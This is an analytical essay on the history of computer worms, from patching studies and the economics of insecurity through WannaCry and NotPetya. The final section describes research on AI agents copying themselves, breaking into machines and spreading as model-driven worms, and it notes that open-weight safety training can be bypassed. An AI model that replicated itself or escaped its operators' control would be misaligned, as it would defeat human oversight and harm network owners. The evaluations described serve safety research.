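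Administrators fixed 16 per cent of the servers within a day, but fewer than a third within two weeks. After three weeks, patching had almost stopped. The curve Rescorla fitted to the first month was

V = 36e^(-0.11t) + 60

where V is the percentage of servers still vulnerable after t days. The first term halves every 6.3 days (ln 2/0.11), so most owners who were going to respond did so quickly. The second term stands for the 60 per cent who had not responded and showed no sign of doing so.

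Slapper appeared on 13 September, when almost 60 per cent of the servers were still vulnerable. It set off a second wave of patching, which also slowed after about three weeks. Rescorla estimated that about a third would remain vulnerable. He divided administrators into three groups of roughly equal size: those who patched when they heard of the flaw, those who waited for an attack before patching, and those who patched at neither point.

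Code Red had set off a similar second wave when it returned in August 2001. The comparison is rough, because the Code Red survey covered only machines the worm had already infected, while Rescorla's included servers whose owners had patched before any attack. In 2004 the network engineer Sean Donelan described what he called the "40/40 rule": about 40 per cent of owners patched before an exploit and another 40 per cent afterwards. That would leave 20 per cent unpatched, fewer than in Rescorla's study. Rescorla cites an earlier survey of a flaw in SSH that also ended with about 20 per cent still vulnerable.

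How quickly servers were patched depended heavily on who ran them. After 27 days, 71 per cent of servers in the smallest groups (one to four machines under the same registered network owner) were still vulnerable, compared with 15 per cent at Verio, the largest hosting company in the sample. Another host, Alabanza, had patched nothing by then but fixed all its servers after Slapper appeared. In the first four weeks, administrators fixed 70 per cent of servers already running the latest version of OpenSSL, but fewer than 10 per cent of those running much older versions.

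Hardly anyone used the easiest defence, which was to turn off an obsolete version of the encryption protocol. This took a small change to a settings file and a restart, but only about five servers consistently showed signs of the change. More than 90 per cent of the suppliers' notices did not mention that only servers with the old protocol were vulnerable, so many administrators probably did not know they had this option.

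The study covered only one flaw, and its sample, found by searching Google, may have missed both neglected private servers and well-run large sites. But Rescorla expected the administrators in the sample to be better than average at patching, since they had chosen security software and mostly ran Unix. If Windows owners had patched at the rate shown by his first curve, 66 per cent of their machines would still have been vulnerable when Sasser appeared, 17 days after the patch for its flaw, and 60 per cent when Slammer appeared, 185 days after its own. The extra five months would have reduced the vulnerable share by only six percentage points.

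Even the early patching would have slowed a randomly scanning worm only modestly. If 40 per cent of owners patch in time, the doubling time grows by a factor of 1/0.6, so a worm that would have doubled every ten seconds doubles about every 17 seconds.

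## Why was the response slow, and was it too slow?

When Sasser struck in 2004, programmers had known how to protect stacks from overflows for about six years, remote logins for nine and password files for at least sixteen. Writers who asked why so many machines still lacked these defences blamed poor incentives, the dominance of Windows, a preoccupation with Morris's conduct, and the growth of the internet. But much of the delay was arguably reasonable.

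### Who bore the cost of weak security?

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that insecurity is due at least as much to bad incentives as to technical difficulty.

Buyers cannot see how secure a program is. Anderson explained why this matters with the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market. Suppose 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each are for sale, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars are left, and the price falls to $1,000. In the same way, a software company that spends money removing flaws cannot charge more for the result. It also gains by selling early, because people want the software that other people use. Anderson thought it perfectly rational for such a company to ship a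 product and "get it right by version 3".

The race to market explains Windows better than it explains the flaws of 1988. The finger server and sendmail came from a university, which was not competing to sell software. But commercial suppliers chose to leave sendmail's debug mode on because customers struggled to configure the program. In *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (2003), Spafford saw the same motive in Windows, which started network services that most people did not need, because leaving them on saved the supplier complaints and requests for help.

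Anderson's other main point was that the people who could protect a machine often did not suffer when it failed. He repeated the economist Hal Varian's suggestion that someone might pay $100 to protect their own computer but not $1 to stop it from attacking Amazon.

Suppose installing a patch takes $25 worth of time, an unpatched machine has a one-in-ten chance of catching a worm, and an infection costs the owner $100. Patching saves the owner $10 on average, which is less than the $25 it costs. If each infection also caused two more, at $100 each, patching would save all owners a combined $30 and would be worth doing. But a worm as thorough as Slammer would soon have infected those two machines from somewhere else, so one owner's patch does little for strangers unless many other owners patch too.

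Varian's figures were a guess, but past worms offer a rough test. The Morris worm made infected machines unusable, and administrators removed it from most sites within two days. Slammer overloaded its victims' own connections, and many sites were blocking it within an hour. Code Red did little to the machines it infected, and their owners were slow to patch them until it returned. Ignorance explains part of the difference, but people acted fastest when the worm disrupted their own systems.

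The best evidence for Anderson's view comes from cash machines. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks spent less on security than European ones but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. Countries differ in other ways too, but this evidence compares real losses under different rules.

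No similar rule made anyone pay for the damage worms caused. *Economics of Information Security* (2005) argues that the internet was insecure partly because liability for attacks was spread across many parties. Slammer, for example, infected 75,000 machines, and it would have been impractical for a victim to sue all their owners.

Incentives do not explain all of the delay. OpenSSL was free, and anyone could read its source code. A flaw found in it in 2002 put owners' own servers at risk, so they had a direct reason to install the fix. Yet most of the servers in Rescorla's study were still vulnerable six weeks later. Many of their administrators had probably either not heard of the flaw or not got round to fixing it.

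### Did the dominance of Windows cause the delay?

In *CyberInsecurity* (September 2003), Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues blamed Microsoft's near-monopoly. Windows made up 94 per cent of the consumer operating software sold in the United States in 2002, so a single flaw could expose most of the world's personal computers. They wanted governments to keep any one operating system below 50 per cent of the machines in a critical industry. The publisher was a trade association that had campaigned against Microsoft in antitrust cases, though it said that it and the writers had reached their conclusions independently. Geer lost his job at the security company @Stake after the report came out, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

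A 50 per cent limit would have reduced the damage more than the speed. A random-scanning worm with half as many targets takes twice as long to double, so Slammer would have doubled every 17 seconds instead of every 8.5, still far too fast for anyone to respond. Witty spread quickly with only about 12,000 vulnerable machines. Slammer would have infected half as many machines, unless its author had also written a version for the other system. Morris's worm already carried programs for two kinds of computer.

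Spafford believed that the variety of operating systems had limited the Morris worm to at most a tenth of the internet, and that growing uniformity had since made the internet more vulnerable. The figures for later scanning worms do not clearly support him. Code Red infected less than 0.4 per cent of the more than 100 million computers then on the internet. Even Blaster, which infected 8 million computers by Microsoft's count, reached less than 8 per cent.

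Diversity also costs money. In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), Dave Aucsmith replied that airlines buy a few types of aircraft because they are cheaper to run and maintain, rather than buying many types in case one has a design defect. He said businesses choose software for the same reason.

The report by Geer and colleagues better explains why people did not patch. Microsoft issued 39 mandatory patches between January and 16 September 2003, one every six or seven days. Because its programs depended so closely on each other, a patch for one could break another. Home users could not keep up, and operators of critical systems did not dare to install patches without long tests.

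But a dominant supplier can also shorten the adoption lag. When Microsoft turned on a firewall by default, it protected a large share of new PCs with one decision. In 1988 and 1989, by contrast, each Unix supplier had to issue its own fix, and some did not.

### Was too much attention paid to Morris?

Hilarie Orman, in *The Morris Worm: A Fifteen-Year Perspective* (2003), recalled that the first reactions centred on ethics. People were outraged that a student had done this, and for several years computer science departments tried to define proper use of a network. GAO listed ethics statements and emergency response centres among the actions agencies had taken. David Emberson, of Sun Microsystems, wanted Morris in prison but thought computer security, like defence, cost a lot of money that people could better spend on other things.

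Nobody worked out which of the worm's methods had infected the most machines, how fast it moved within a site compared with between sites, or whether its password guessing had been worth the effort. Orman thought this was a result of the "legal hubbub". The evidence disappeared as sites repaired their own machines, so engineers had little basis for deciding which defence to build first.

Punishing one author could do little to stop the next author. By 2003, according to Spafford, courts had convicted fewer than a dozen people of crimes involving malware, although programmers had written tens of thousands of viruses and worms. The Philippines did not prosecute Onel de Guzman, whom investigators identified as the author of ILOVEYOU, because what he was accused of was not a crime there in 2000.

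Technical work continued despite the concern with ethics. Spafford, who criticised Morris's conduct at length, also helped Dan Farmer write COPS, a program that checked Unix machines for known weaknesses, and worked with Gene Kim on Tripwire, which detected altered files. Researchers wrote at least 80 papers on buffer overflows in the 15 years after the worm, but too few suppliers used the results.

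Orman traces most work on firewalls to alarms that predated the worm, including break-ins that Brian Reid saw in 1986 before he built a firewall for Digital Equipment Corporation. The worm's effect on internet standards was mixed. *Security issues are not discussed in this memo* (Kleinrock, 2026) quotes an email exchange in which Greg Skinner recalled that the worm had made standards writers more aware of security. Brian Carpenter recalled in the same exchange that standards documents routinely had a section on security from about 1989, but that for many years most of these sections were very weak. Many consisted of the sentence "Security issues are not discussed in this memo."

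### A new internet every fourteen months

The internet grew from about 60,000 computers in late 1988 to over 100 million by the summer of 2001, doubling about every 14 months on average. At any time, roughly half the machines had been connected for little more than a year. Spafford noted that most people who ran internet computers in 1988 were professionals, while most of those in 2003 had little or no training. In March 2001, eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* reported that many technology consultants did not remember the Morris worm.

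Forgetting cannot explain the early lapses, though. NASA's DECnet sites were still leaving a known opening unprotected in December 1988, and the WANK worm found accounts with obvious passwords less than a year after Morris's worm had guessed such passwords.

Rapid growth left the internet with inexperienced owners, but it should also have helped, because suppliers decided how safe new machines were when they arrived. If half the machines are always less than about 14 months old, a defence that suppliers build into every new machine reaches half the internet in that time, even if nobody touches an old one. Yet suppliers took years to make shadow password files and firewalls standard.

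### Did administrators know about the flaws and ignore them?

Two of the worm's four ways in relied on well-known flaws that administrators had failed to fix, though people often say this of the worm as a whole. Researchers had published the weakness of ordinary passwords in 1979, and many sites knew the risk of trusting other machines but accepted it for convenience.

The finger overflow surprised even experts. Paul Vixie, who worked at Digital and had long known about sendmail's debug hole, called the finger bug "a big surprise" in *a holiday gift from Robert "wormer" Morris* (1988). Programmers knew that `gets` was unsafe, but nobody seems to have produced evidence that anyone had noticed the danger in this server.

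The evidence conflicts on whether the sendmail flaw was known before the worm. The MIT analysts wrote in *Sendmail Debug Mode* that several people had told Berkeley years earlier that the debug option was on by default. Chris Torek insisted in *sendmail/ftpd security-holes raise their ugly heads again* (1989) that nobody had ever reported the problem to Berkeley. He said that people who called it well known always turned out, when asked, to have heard so from a friend of a friend. Bill Nowicki, Sun's sendmail engineer in 1988, wrote in *Questions about UNIX viruses* (1991) that the flaw "was news to me".

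Yet at least four people claimed to have known about the hole. Besides Vixie, Scott Dorsey (1991) said he had known in 1987 and got into a good deal of trouble over it. Emberson (1988) wrote within a week of the worm that he had known for at least four years. He had learned of it from a paper that Matt Bishop considered too dangerous to publish and gave only to people who could fix some of the problems. Emberson and Nowicki both worked for Sun. If both were right, the warning reached the company but not the engineer who needed it. Matt Crawford (1988) replied that if anyone at Sun knew, the company had no excuse for shipping the program with the hole open.

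All this testimony dates from after the worm, when it was easy to claim foresight. The witnesses also disagreed about how many people knew. Dorsey called the flaw well known. Vixie had assumed the same, but then limited the claim to people who liked to tinker with sendmail's source code. If the narrower claim was right, it would explain why others had never heard of the flaw. In *sendmail debug thingy*, Jyrki Kuoppala (1991) writes that he came across the flaw by chance and told some friends and his local administrators, but did not know of a good way to report it more widely.

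Other people had the same difficulty. In *two bugs in sendmail* (1984), Keith Muller offered to send details of two other serious flaws, but only to the administrator's account on each machine, because he could think of no better way to keep them from intruders. Torek called the dilemma a "bootstrap problem". Suppliers would not fix flaws without pressure, but people were under pressure to keep flaws secret until they were fixed.

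Even an administrator who knew about the flaw might have been unable to fix it. MIT's Project Athena turned debug mode off, but many sites had only the compiled program and lacked the source code normally needed to change it. Spafford compared blaming such sites to blaming an arson victim for not building her house of fireproof metal.

Suppliers had less excuse for leaving the sendmail hole open once the worm had made it famous. In September 1989, John Chambers (1989) found signs of it on a commercial workstation, though he could not confirm that an intruder could use it. Two years later, Chambers (1991) described a flaw in a text editor that could make a user run commands hidden in a file. One supplier still had it switched on eight years after the first public warnings. Digital took nearly a decade to fix a flaw in some versions of its Unix, where a blank line in the password file could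 give anyone an administrator's powers. Suppliers could move faster, as Sun did when Paul O'Neill reported a different flaw. Its staff worked out a fix that night and put it on the network within a month.

CERT gave people somewhere to report flaws, but it could not make suppliers act. In 1994, Liudvikas Bukys told Sun and CERT about a flaw in the program that sends automatic holiday replies and suggested warning every Unix supplier, but nobody did.

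### The verdicts of Spafford and Orman

Spafford and Orman both looked back on the worm in 2003, the year of Slammer and Blaster. Spafford concluded that computer professionals had either failed to learn the lessons of 1988 or "failed to value them". The three kinds of flaw he identified in the worm's attacks (misplaced trust, buffer overflows and poor default settings) were still common. Buffer overflows accounted for more than a quarter of newly reported flaws. He doubted that CERT had much effect, since its warnings, when they appeared at all, came weeks or months after the same news on mailing lists. He expected to write much the same paper again in 2013 or 2018.

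Orman agreed that nobody had treated the worm as a wake-up call. She was less inclined to blame the profession, and asked why selling protection against each new attack was more profitable than producing secure software. She predicted that if somebody combined new weaknesses as cleverly as Morris had, an effective defence would probably take at least two decades. Defences against stack overflows took nearly that long, coming into general use 16 to 19 years after the worm.

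The dates support the explanation "failed to value" better than "failed to learn", because suppliers had working defences but were slow to include them. Anderson's argument also predicts this delay.

### Was the delay reasonable?

The emergency response was quick. Volunteers produced a corrected sendmail patch within 18 hours, and DARPA founded CERT within weeks. Spafford warned against overreacting to an attack that had affected less than a tenth of an insecure network for a few days. He also opposed restricting communication or access to source code, because both had helped people defeat the worm.

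For the next ten years, worms were a small problem. Suppose a worm like Morris's struck once a decade and cost $10 million, the top of the range GAO quoted. That is about $17 a year for each of 60,000 machines, or perhaps an hour of an administrator's time. A site that spent much more than that on defences against worms alone would have lost money.

This calculation leaves out the chance of a worse worm and the harm done by human intruders. GAO noted that a few changes to the program could have caused widespread damage. If one worm in ten had been a hundred times as costly, the expected loss would have risen from $17 to about $180 per machine per year. Human intruders also exploited the same weaknesses, buffer overflows and poor passwords, throughout the 1990s, so a defence against worms would have paid for itself partly by keeping intruders out. The argument for modest spending is fairly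 strong for 1990 but weak for 2000, when far more people and businesses depended on the network and mass outbreaks had already returned with Melissa.

Some defences had to wait. Checking every use of memory slowed programs too much, and ordinary PC processors had no simple way to make memory non-executable. Replacing all the software written in C would have cost far more than any worm had.

### What could have happened sooner?

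Fixing individual flaws more diligently would not have been enough. Anderson imagined a system with a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, or 1 per cent of the total, and so has only a 1 per cent chance of finding the attacker's bug. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10 per cent, which seems to be an arithmetic error; the corrected figures strengthen his case.) He thought defenders could overcome this disadvantage if a single change, such as a new compiler, could remove a whole class of flaws at once.

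StackGuard was a change of that kind, and it could probably have come years earlier. The prototype took only days to write and needed no new hardware. A research programme aimed at the worm's methods would have had a good chance of finding it, though this is easier to see in hindsight than it was in 1989. It is harder to excuse the five years or more that the main compilers then took to add such a check.

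The most avoidable delays were in adopting defences that already existed and had only minor drawbacks. Suppliers could have made shadow password files standard around 1990 and shipped machines with unneeded services turned off, though this would have caused some inconvenience and more calls for help. These changes would have left Code Red far fewer office computers to infect, but they would not have stopped every later worm, because a public web server has to accept connections.

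Slow patching by owners was harder to avoid. People who did not know they ran a web server, or who faced a new patch every week, were never going to install every patch by hand.

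## What ended the years of mass worms, and what still got through?

Large worm outbreaks became rare after 2004, partly because Microsoft stopped relying on owners to defend their PCs and shipped Windows with a firewall and automatic patching turned on, and partly because criminals found quieter ways to make money. The worms that still got through mostly reached machines without those defences or used passwords to get in.

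### What Microsoft changed

On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates sent all Microsoft staff a memo on "Trustworthy computing". Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* traces the memo to attacks such as Code Red, Nimda and ILOVEYOU. *Writing Secure Code*, a book co-written by the security specialist Michael Howard, may also have helped prompt it. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022), Howard recalls briefing Gates on vulnerabilities for two hours in December 2001 and giving him a copy. Gates emailed the following Monday to say he had read it and loved it.

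Gates wrote that when staff faced a choice between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". He also wanted customers to receive fixes automatically. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the memo in full. It mocked one of the memo's examples, a change to Outlook that stopped malicious attachments from launching automatically, because Microsoft had taken years to make it. In response to the memo, about 7,000 Microsoft programmers stopped development for February 2002 to take security training, according to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002): “Trustworthy Computing”*.

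Training programmers did little for the machines already in use. Slammer, Blaster and Sasser all came after the memo, and all exploited flaws that Microsoft had already patched. Getting patches onto machines was the harder job. *Anyone Else Seeing this Error?* (Jenkins, Kalligeros and colleagues, 2020) describes how slowly this improved. Before Windows 98, owners had to find patches on a website. Windows 98 could notify them of critical patches, and Windows ME, in 2000, could check for patches automatically if the owner turned the feature on.

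In October 2003 Microsoft began releasing its patches together on the second Tuesday of each month, instead of one every few days. Administrators could plan for them, and had Monday to deal with whatever had broken over the weekend. The schedule also let attackers plan, and they learned to work out from each patch which flaw it fixed and write an exploit for machines that had not yet installed it. The day after each release therefore became known as "Exploit Wednesday".

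The largest change came in August 2004 with Service Pack 2, an update for Windows XP that Microsoft had first scheduled for 2003. eWeek's *Microsoft to Roll Out XP SP2 in August* describes it as almost entirely a security update and says its most important change was turning on the Windows firewall by default. The firewall blocked unrequested connections to the kinds of service that Blaster and Sasser had attacked. The update also turned on automatic patching unless owners opted out. Microsoft distributed more than 106 million copies in two months, about 90 million as downloads and the rest on CD, according to Bekker (2004) in *Microsoft*.

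### Did up-to-date machines rise from 5 to 90 per cent?

Jenkins and colleagues write that the new default raised patching rates on Windows XP from 5 to 90 per cent, and Halstead and Righetti repeat the claim. The figures come from *Planet Scale Software Updates* by Gkantsidis, Karagiannis and colleagues (2006), who measured two different groups of machines.

The 5 per cent figure comes from one Microsoft download server. People at about 70,000 internet addresses used it to fetch Service Pack 2, mostly by hand. To save bandwidth, the server sent only the differences between each new file and the version already on the machine, so each request showed how old that version was. Fewer than 5 per cent of these people had the most recent patches, and 60 per cent were still running Windows XP as first released.

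The 90 per cent figure is from January 2006 and covers about 300 million machines that regularly checked Microsoft's servers for patches. Most of the time, fewer than 10 per cent of them needed a patch.

Both samples make the rise look bigger. The first was mainly people who updated by hand, so it probably left out many whose machines already updated themselves. The second left out machines whose owners had turned updating off. Patching almost certainly improved a great deal, but nobody measured a rise from 5 to 90 per cent in the same population.

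The same study's record of how fast one patch spread is better evidence. Microsoft released a security patch during the recording period, and within two days at most, fewer than 20 per cent of the machines still needed it. Even automatic patching could not be instant, because only about a fifth of the machines were always online. Rescorla's 2002 study of web servers found much slower patching, with more than two-thirds still vulnerable after two weeks.

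Patching alone would not have stopped the fastest worms. Even if owners had patched nine in ten vulnerable machines, Slammer infections would still have doubled about every 85 seconds. A firewall could do more against such a worm, because it blocked the connection even if the machine was unpatched.

### Did the changes work?

The security company Symantec tracked bots, computers that an attacker controls remotely, scanning the internet for more machines to hijack. CRN's *Symantec* reports that the number of scanning machines fell from an average of 30,000 a day in the first half of 2004 to 5,000 in the second. Most of the drop came in mid-August, within two weeks of Service Pack 2's release. The Honeynet Project, which studies attackers by setting up bait computers, had just estimated that attackers might control as many as a million machines. Both findings could be right, since a machine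 can stop scanning and remain under an attacker's control.

Microsoft's own evidence for the benefits of Service Pack 2 is weaker than it looks. Microsoft engineer Matthew Braverman told eWeek that 79 per cent of the Blaster infections the company's removal tool cleaned up were on the original Windows XP, 21 per cent were on Service Pack 1, and almost none were on Service Pack 2. But Service Pack 2 included the patch for Blaster's flaw, so the figures are little guide to how well its firewall would stop a new worm. Microsoft also says in eWeek's *Sasser* that recovery took 38 days after Blaster but only five after Sasser. Sasser struck three months before Service Pack 2 came out, so the faster recovery was due to a better emergency procedure.

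### Seventeen major worms

The best long record of the decline is a list of costly cyber events since 1998 by Tom Johansmeyer, a researcher at the University of Kent. Halstead and Righetti analysed the worms on it. To qualify, an event had to affect a "significant" number of companies and be publicly claimed to have cost at least $800 million. Johansmeyer never defined "significant" exactly, but more than 25 companies would certainly count and more than ten plausibly would. In The Loop's *Surprising stats the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes*, he explains that he adjusted the costs to 2023 prices and chose $800 million over $1 billion because the lower threshold added two events. The resulting list has 21 events, 17 of them worms.

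| Years | Spread by email | Spread without user action | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2004 | 9 | 3 (Code Red, Slammer, Sasser) | 1 (Nimda) | 13 |
| 2005–2008 | 1 (Storm Worm) | 1 (Conficker) | 0 | 2 |
| 2009–2023 | 0 | 2 (WannaCry, NotPetya) | 0 | 2 |

The cost figures behind the list are very unreliable, as Johansmeyer acknowledges. They put two email worms, SoBig and MyDoom, at $65 billion and $67 billion, with no explanation of how those sums were calculated. At one congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for SoBig ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Where sources disagreed, Johansmeyer took the higher figure to show that even high estimates left cyber losses smaller than many people argued. The list includes Melissa, though the $80 million figure in its author's plea agreement would be far too low to qualify. Blaster, which infected millions of machines, is not on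 the list.

Halstead and Righetti found no reason to think that the exaggeration had changed over time, so they treat the list as weak evidence of a real decline. But their own account suggests a possible reason: many of the early figures came from consultancies that may have profited from alarming numbers. If such firms were readier to publish an estimate in 2003 than in 2013, the list makes the decline look steeper than it was. Still, publicity seems unlikely to explain the whole drop from 13 worms in six years to four in the next nineteen. The infection counts, though rough, also point to a decline. Six of the 13 early worms reportedly infected more than a million machines each, and neither of the two in 2017 did, although the internet was far larger by then.

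Malware also took more work to write. Halstead and Righetti cite Calleja and colleagues (2018), who estimated that the average program in their sample took about one person-month in 2000 and about ten by 2018. ILOVEYOU took two person-weeks, Sasser two person-months and MyDoom eight person-months. Halstead and Righetti think that WannaCry and NotPetya needed at least a person-year of work by people as skilled as state hackers. Better defences would explain this rise, but so would a criminal industry building more elaborate products.

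### Did criminals lose interest in worms?

People kept writing malware. Schneier, in *Attack Trends*, reports more than 1,000 new worms and viruses in the last six months of 2004. The Finnish security company F-Secure found that the number of known viruses rose from 110,000 to about 150,000 in the second half of 2005, according to iTnews' *End of 2005 sees virus count rise with ‘alarming force’* (2005). Yet F-Secure counted only two major outbreaks in that time. It also noted a spate of phishing, in which criminals use fake messages to trick people into giving away passwords or bank details.

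Criminals who want money have good reasons to avoid releasing a large worm. It draws police attention and may hit the country that shelters them. If they want ransoms, they have to negotiate with thousands of small victims instead of a few rich ones. Costly incidents continued in other forms. In an interview with War on the Rocks, Johansmeyer named four events he had since added to his list, none of which was a worm. MOVEit, CDK and Change Healthcare were thefts or extortion by criminals, and CrowdStrike was a faulty software update.

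But criminals still used worms where the defences were weak. A worm called Zotob caused one of the two outbreaks of late 2005, and F-Secure told the Mail & Guardian that rival gangs fought over the PCs it had hijacked. Windows 2000, then still the most common operating system in companies, had no equivalent of XP's new firewall. A change in criminals' tastes also does not easily explain the sudden drop in scanning in August 2004, because tastes would have changed more gradually.

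Changes in software had ended types of malware before. HITB's *Strange decline computer worms* compares the lull after Sasser with the disappearance after Windows 95 of boot-sector viruses, which ran when a computer started up. Viruses inside Office documents, like Melissa, became much rarer after Office 2000.

Halstead and Righetti credit mail filters with ending the big email worms. Firewalls and faster patching don't explain it, because those worms relied on people opening attachments. Microsoft introduced a filter in 2003 and reported in 2004 that it stopped more than 90 per cent of spam. Melissa sent 50 copies from each infected machine, so without a filter it would spread if more than one in 50 recipients opened the document. If a filter stopped 90 per cent of the copies, five would get through, and more than one in five of those recipients would have to open the document for the outbreak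 to grow. At the 99.9 per cent that Google now claims for spam, an average of one copy would get through for every 20 infected machines, and the worm would die out even if everyone who received it opened it. A new worm is harder to recognise than ordinary spam, so real filters probably stopped a smaller share of worms at first.

Better defences therefore seem to be the main reason that amateurs stopped causing mass outbreaks. The appeal of less conspicuous crime better explains why skilled criminals seldom wrote worms, even though they still could have. One group did write a worm but found it too successful.

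### Conficker and Mirai

Conficker appeared in November 2008, about four weeks after Microsoft issued an emergency patch for the Windows flaw it exploited. It infected about 10 million machines. Later versions also spread on USB sticks and guessed weak passwords on office networks, so patching did not always keep them out. Halstead and Righetti attribute the worm to a Ukrainian cybercrime group that meant to make money from the hijacked machines. The worm spread so far that security specialists worldwide were watching it, and the group never used it for a major attack.

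In 2016, Mirai attacked devices that few owners thought of as computers, such as security cameras, video recorders and home routers. It tried about 60 factory-set combinations of user name and password. This was easier than guessing the weak passwords people chose for themselves, as the Morris worm had done, because manufacturers often gave every unit of a product the same password and many owners never changed it.

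A device infected with Mirai looked for others and reported any password that worked to a server. The server then installed the program on the new device, so Mirai was not quite a self-contained worm. Its creators gathered several hundred thousand devices this way and used them to flood targets with traffic. They also published the code, so others could build their own versions. In October 2016 an attack using Mirai overwhelmed Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites' addresses, and many people could not reach Twitter, Netflix and other large sites for hours. Microsoft's changes did not help because the devices did not run Windows and most never updated themselves.

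### WannaCry and NotPetya

The two worms of 2017 both used an exploit called EternalBlue, which attacked an old version of the Windows file-sharing service. The US National Security Agency (NSA) spent nearly a year finding the flaw and writing the exploit, then used it to spy for at least five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole the exploit. Early in 2017 the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April.

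WannaCry began spreading on 12 May, 59 days after the patch. Each copy scanned for vulnerable machines on its own network and at random internet addresses, broke in with EternalBlue, encrypted the victim's files and displayed a ransom note. It infected about 230,000 machines in 150 countries. Eling recounts in *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* that staff in Britain's National Health Service found red screens with a demand for $300 in bitcoin.

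Automatic updating had done less for organisations like these than for home users, because administrators wanted to test patches first. They had some reason to be cautious. Jenkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 50 administrators estimated, on average, that 8.6 per cent of patches failed. British government guidance recommends installing patches within two weeks, soon enough to have stopped WannaCry.

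WannaCry contained a kill switch. On each new machine, it first tried to contact a website with a long, meaningless name that nobody had registered, and it quit if the site answered. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, found the name in the code on the day of the outbreak and registered it, hoping to track infected machines as they tried to make contact. The site now answered, so new copies shut down without encrypting anything. The attack had lasted about seven hours. Victims did not get their files back, and a machine that could not reach the website was still at risk.

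Nobody outside the group that wrote WannaCry knows why it included the check. The group may have wanted the worm to quit on researchers' test systems, which often answer every request a program makes. Morris's one-in-seven rule had protected his worm against false answers, but WannaCry had no such safeguard.

WannaCry was also a poor way to make money. The bitcoin addresses it gave victims received only about $250,000. The United States has charged three North Koreans over the attack, and North Korean hackers had already taken $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in a targeted theft.

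NotPetya followed on 27 June, 105 days after the patch. Russian attackers broke into the supplier of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that 80 per cent of Ukrainian companies used, and sent the worm to its customers. Inside a company, NotPetya spread with EternalBlue and a second NSA exploit. It also collected passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to others, so it could infect patched machines too. Morris's worm had likewise used passwords from one machine to enter the next. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but nobody could recover the files. It reached the shipping company Maersk through computers in Ukraine and also hit companies in Russia.

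Halstead and Righetti put NotPetya's cost at between $3 billion and $10 billion and WannaCry's at between $1 billion and $4 billion. The $10 billion figure rests on a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues, who added $1.8 billion in losses at eight companies to $7.3 billion in lost revenue in those companies' supply chains. Their total leaves out Ukrainian firms, which had most of the infections, but includes sales that competitors may have picked up. The $3 billion figure starts from a Ukrainian minister's claim that the attack cost 0.5 per cent of the country's GDP. In *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*, Johansmeyer treats that claim as the worst case.

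Halstead and Righetti argue that the exploit was the hardest part of both worms to obtain. They estimate that the rest of WannaCry took between three person-months and two person-years, which is too wide a range to settle the matter. The timing is better evidence for their claim, because Johansmeyer's list has no worms for more than eight years after Conficker and then two within eleven weeks of the leak. But having the exploit was not enough, since anyone could download EternalBlue after 14 April and no lone hacker is known to have turned it into a destructive worm before most machines had the patch.

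## Can a worm now use an AI model to choose its own attacks?

From Morris's program to NotPetya, worms used attack methods that people had written in advance. In June 2026 a group led from the University of Toronto described a worm that uses a publicly downloadable AI model to work out an attack for each machine it meets. In a week it spread to about 60 per cent of an isolated test network. The researchers had put at least one flaw in every machine, and the worm still relied on ordinary code written by people for much of what it did.

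### Models, agents and weights

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training sets the values of its parameters, or weights, which determine what it writes and usually number in the billions. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or email, that it uses over many steps. Software called a harness runs the model's commands and returns the results to it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their most capable models on computers they control, so they can refuse requests and close accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model themselves. Its developer cannot switch off other people's copies, and whoever runs a copy can get around its safety training.

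The weights are large for a worm to copy. The Slammer worm was 404 bytes long, while a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Rounding each parameter to half a byte, a common way to fit a model on a smaller machine, reduces that to 13.5 gigabytes. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, the full version takes 72 minutes to copy and the rounded one takes 18.

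The target machine also has to be able to run the model, which at this size usually requires a GPU (a processor originally designed for graphics) with plenty of memory. A worm can avoid both problems by keeping its model on a few powerful machines and having copies elsewhere query it over the network, but then defenders can disable many copies at once by finding those machines.

### Copying without breaking in

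Early experiments left out the break-in and tested only whether an agent could make a running copy of itself. In one study at Fudan University in Shanghai, an agent using Meta's Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) succeeded in half its trials, and one using Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) in nine out of ten. Neither was among the strongest models of the time. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a commentary on the study, points to gaps in its statistics and notes that the agents made their copies on a separate filesystem. The agents had shown that they could install themselves somewhere new, which is much less than breaking into someone else's computer.

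In a larger study reported in March 2025, the Fudan group gave the same kind of task to 32 AI systems, and 11 of them copied themselves.

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion with RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks. They divided self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, installing a copy on new hardware, and keeping it running there for a long time. None of the five leading models they tested posed a credible threat of doing all four, though they succeeded at many tasks and were improving rapidly. The results are compatible because the Fudan systems had to do much less.

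### Breaking in and starting a copy

In May 2026 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous capabilities in AI, reported on a test that also required agents to break into the target computer. An agent had to get in through a flawed web application, install the software needed to run a model, copy a model's weights across, and start a new agent there, which then had to do the same to the next machine. Palisade used four well-known types of flaw, including poor checks on what visitors type and on which pages they may open.

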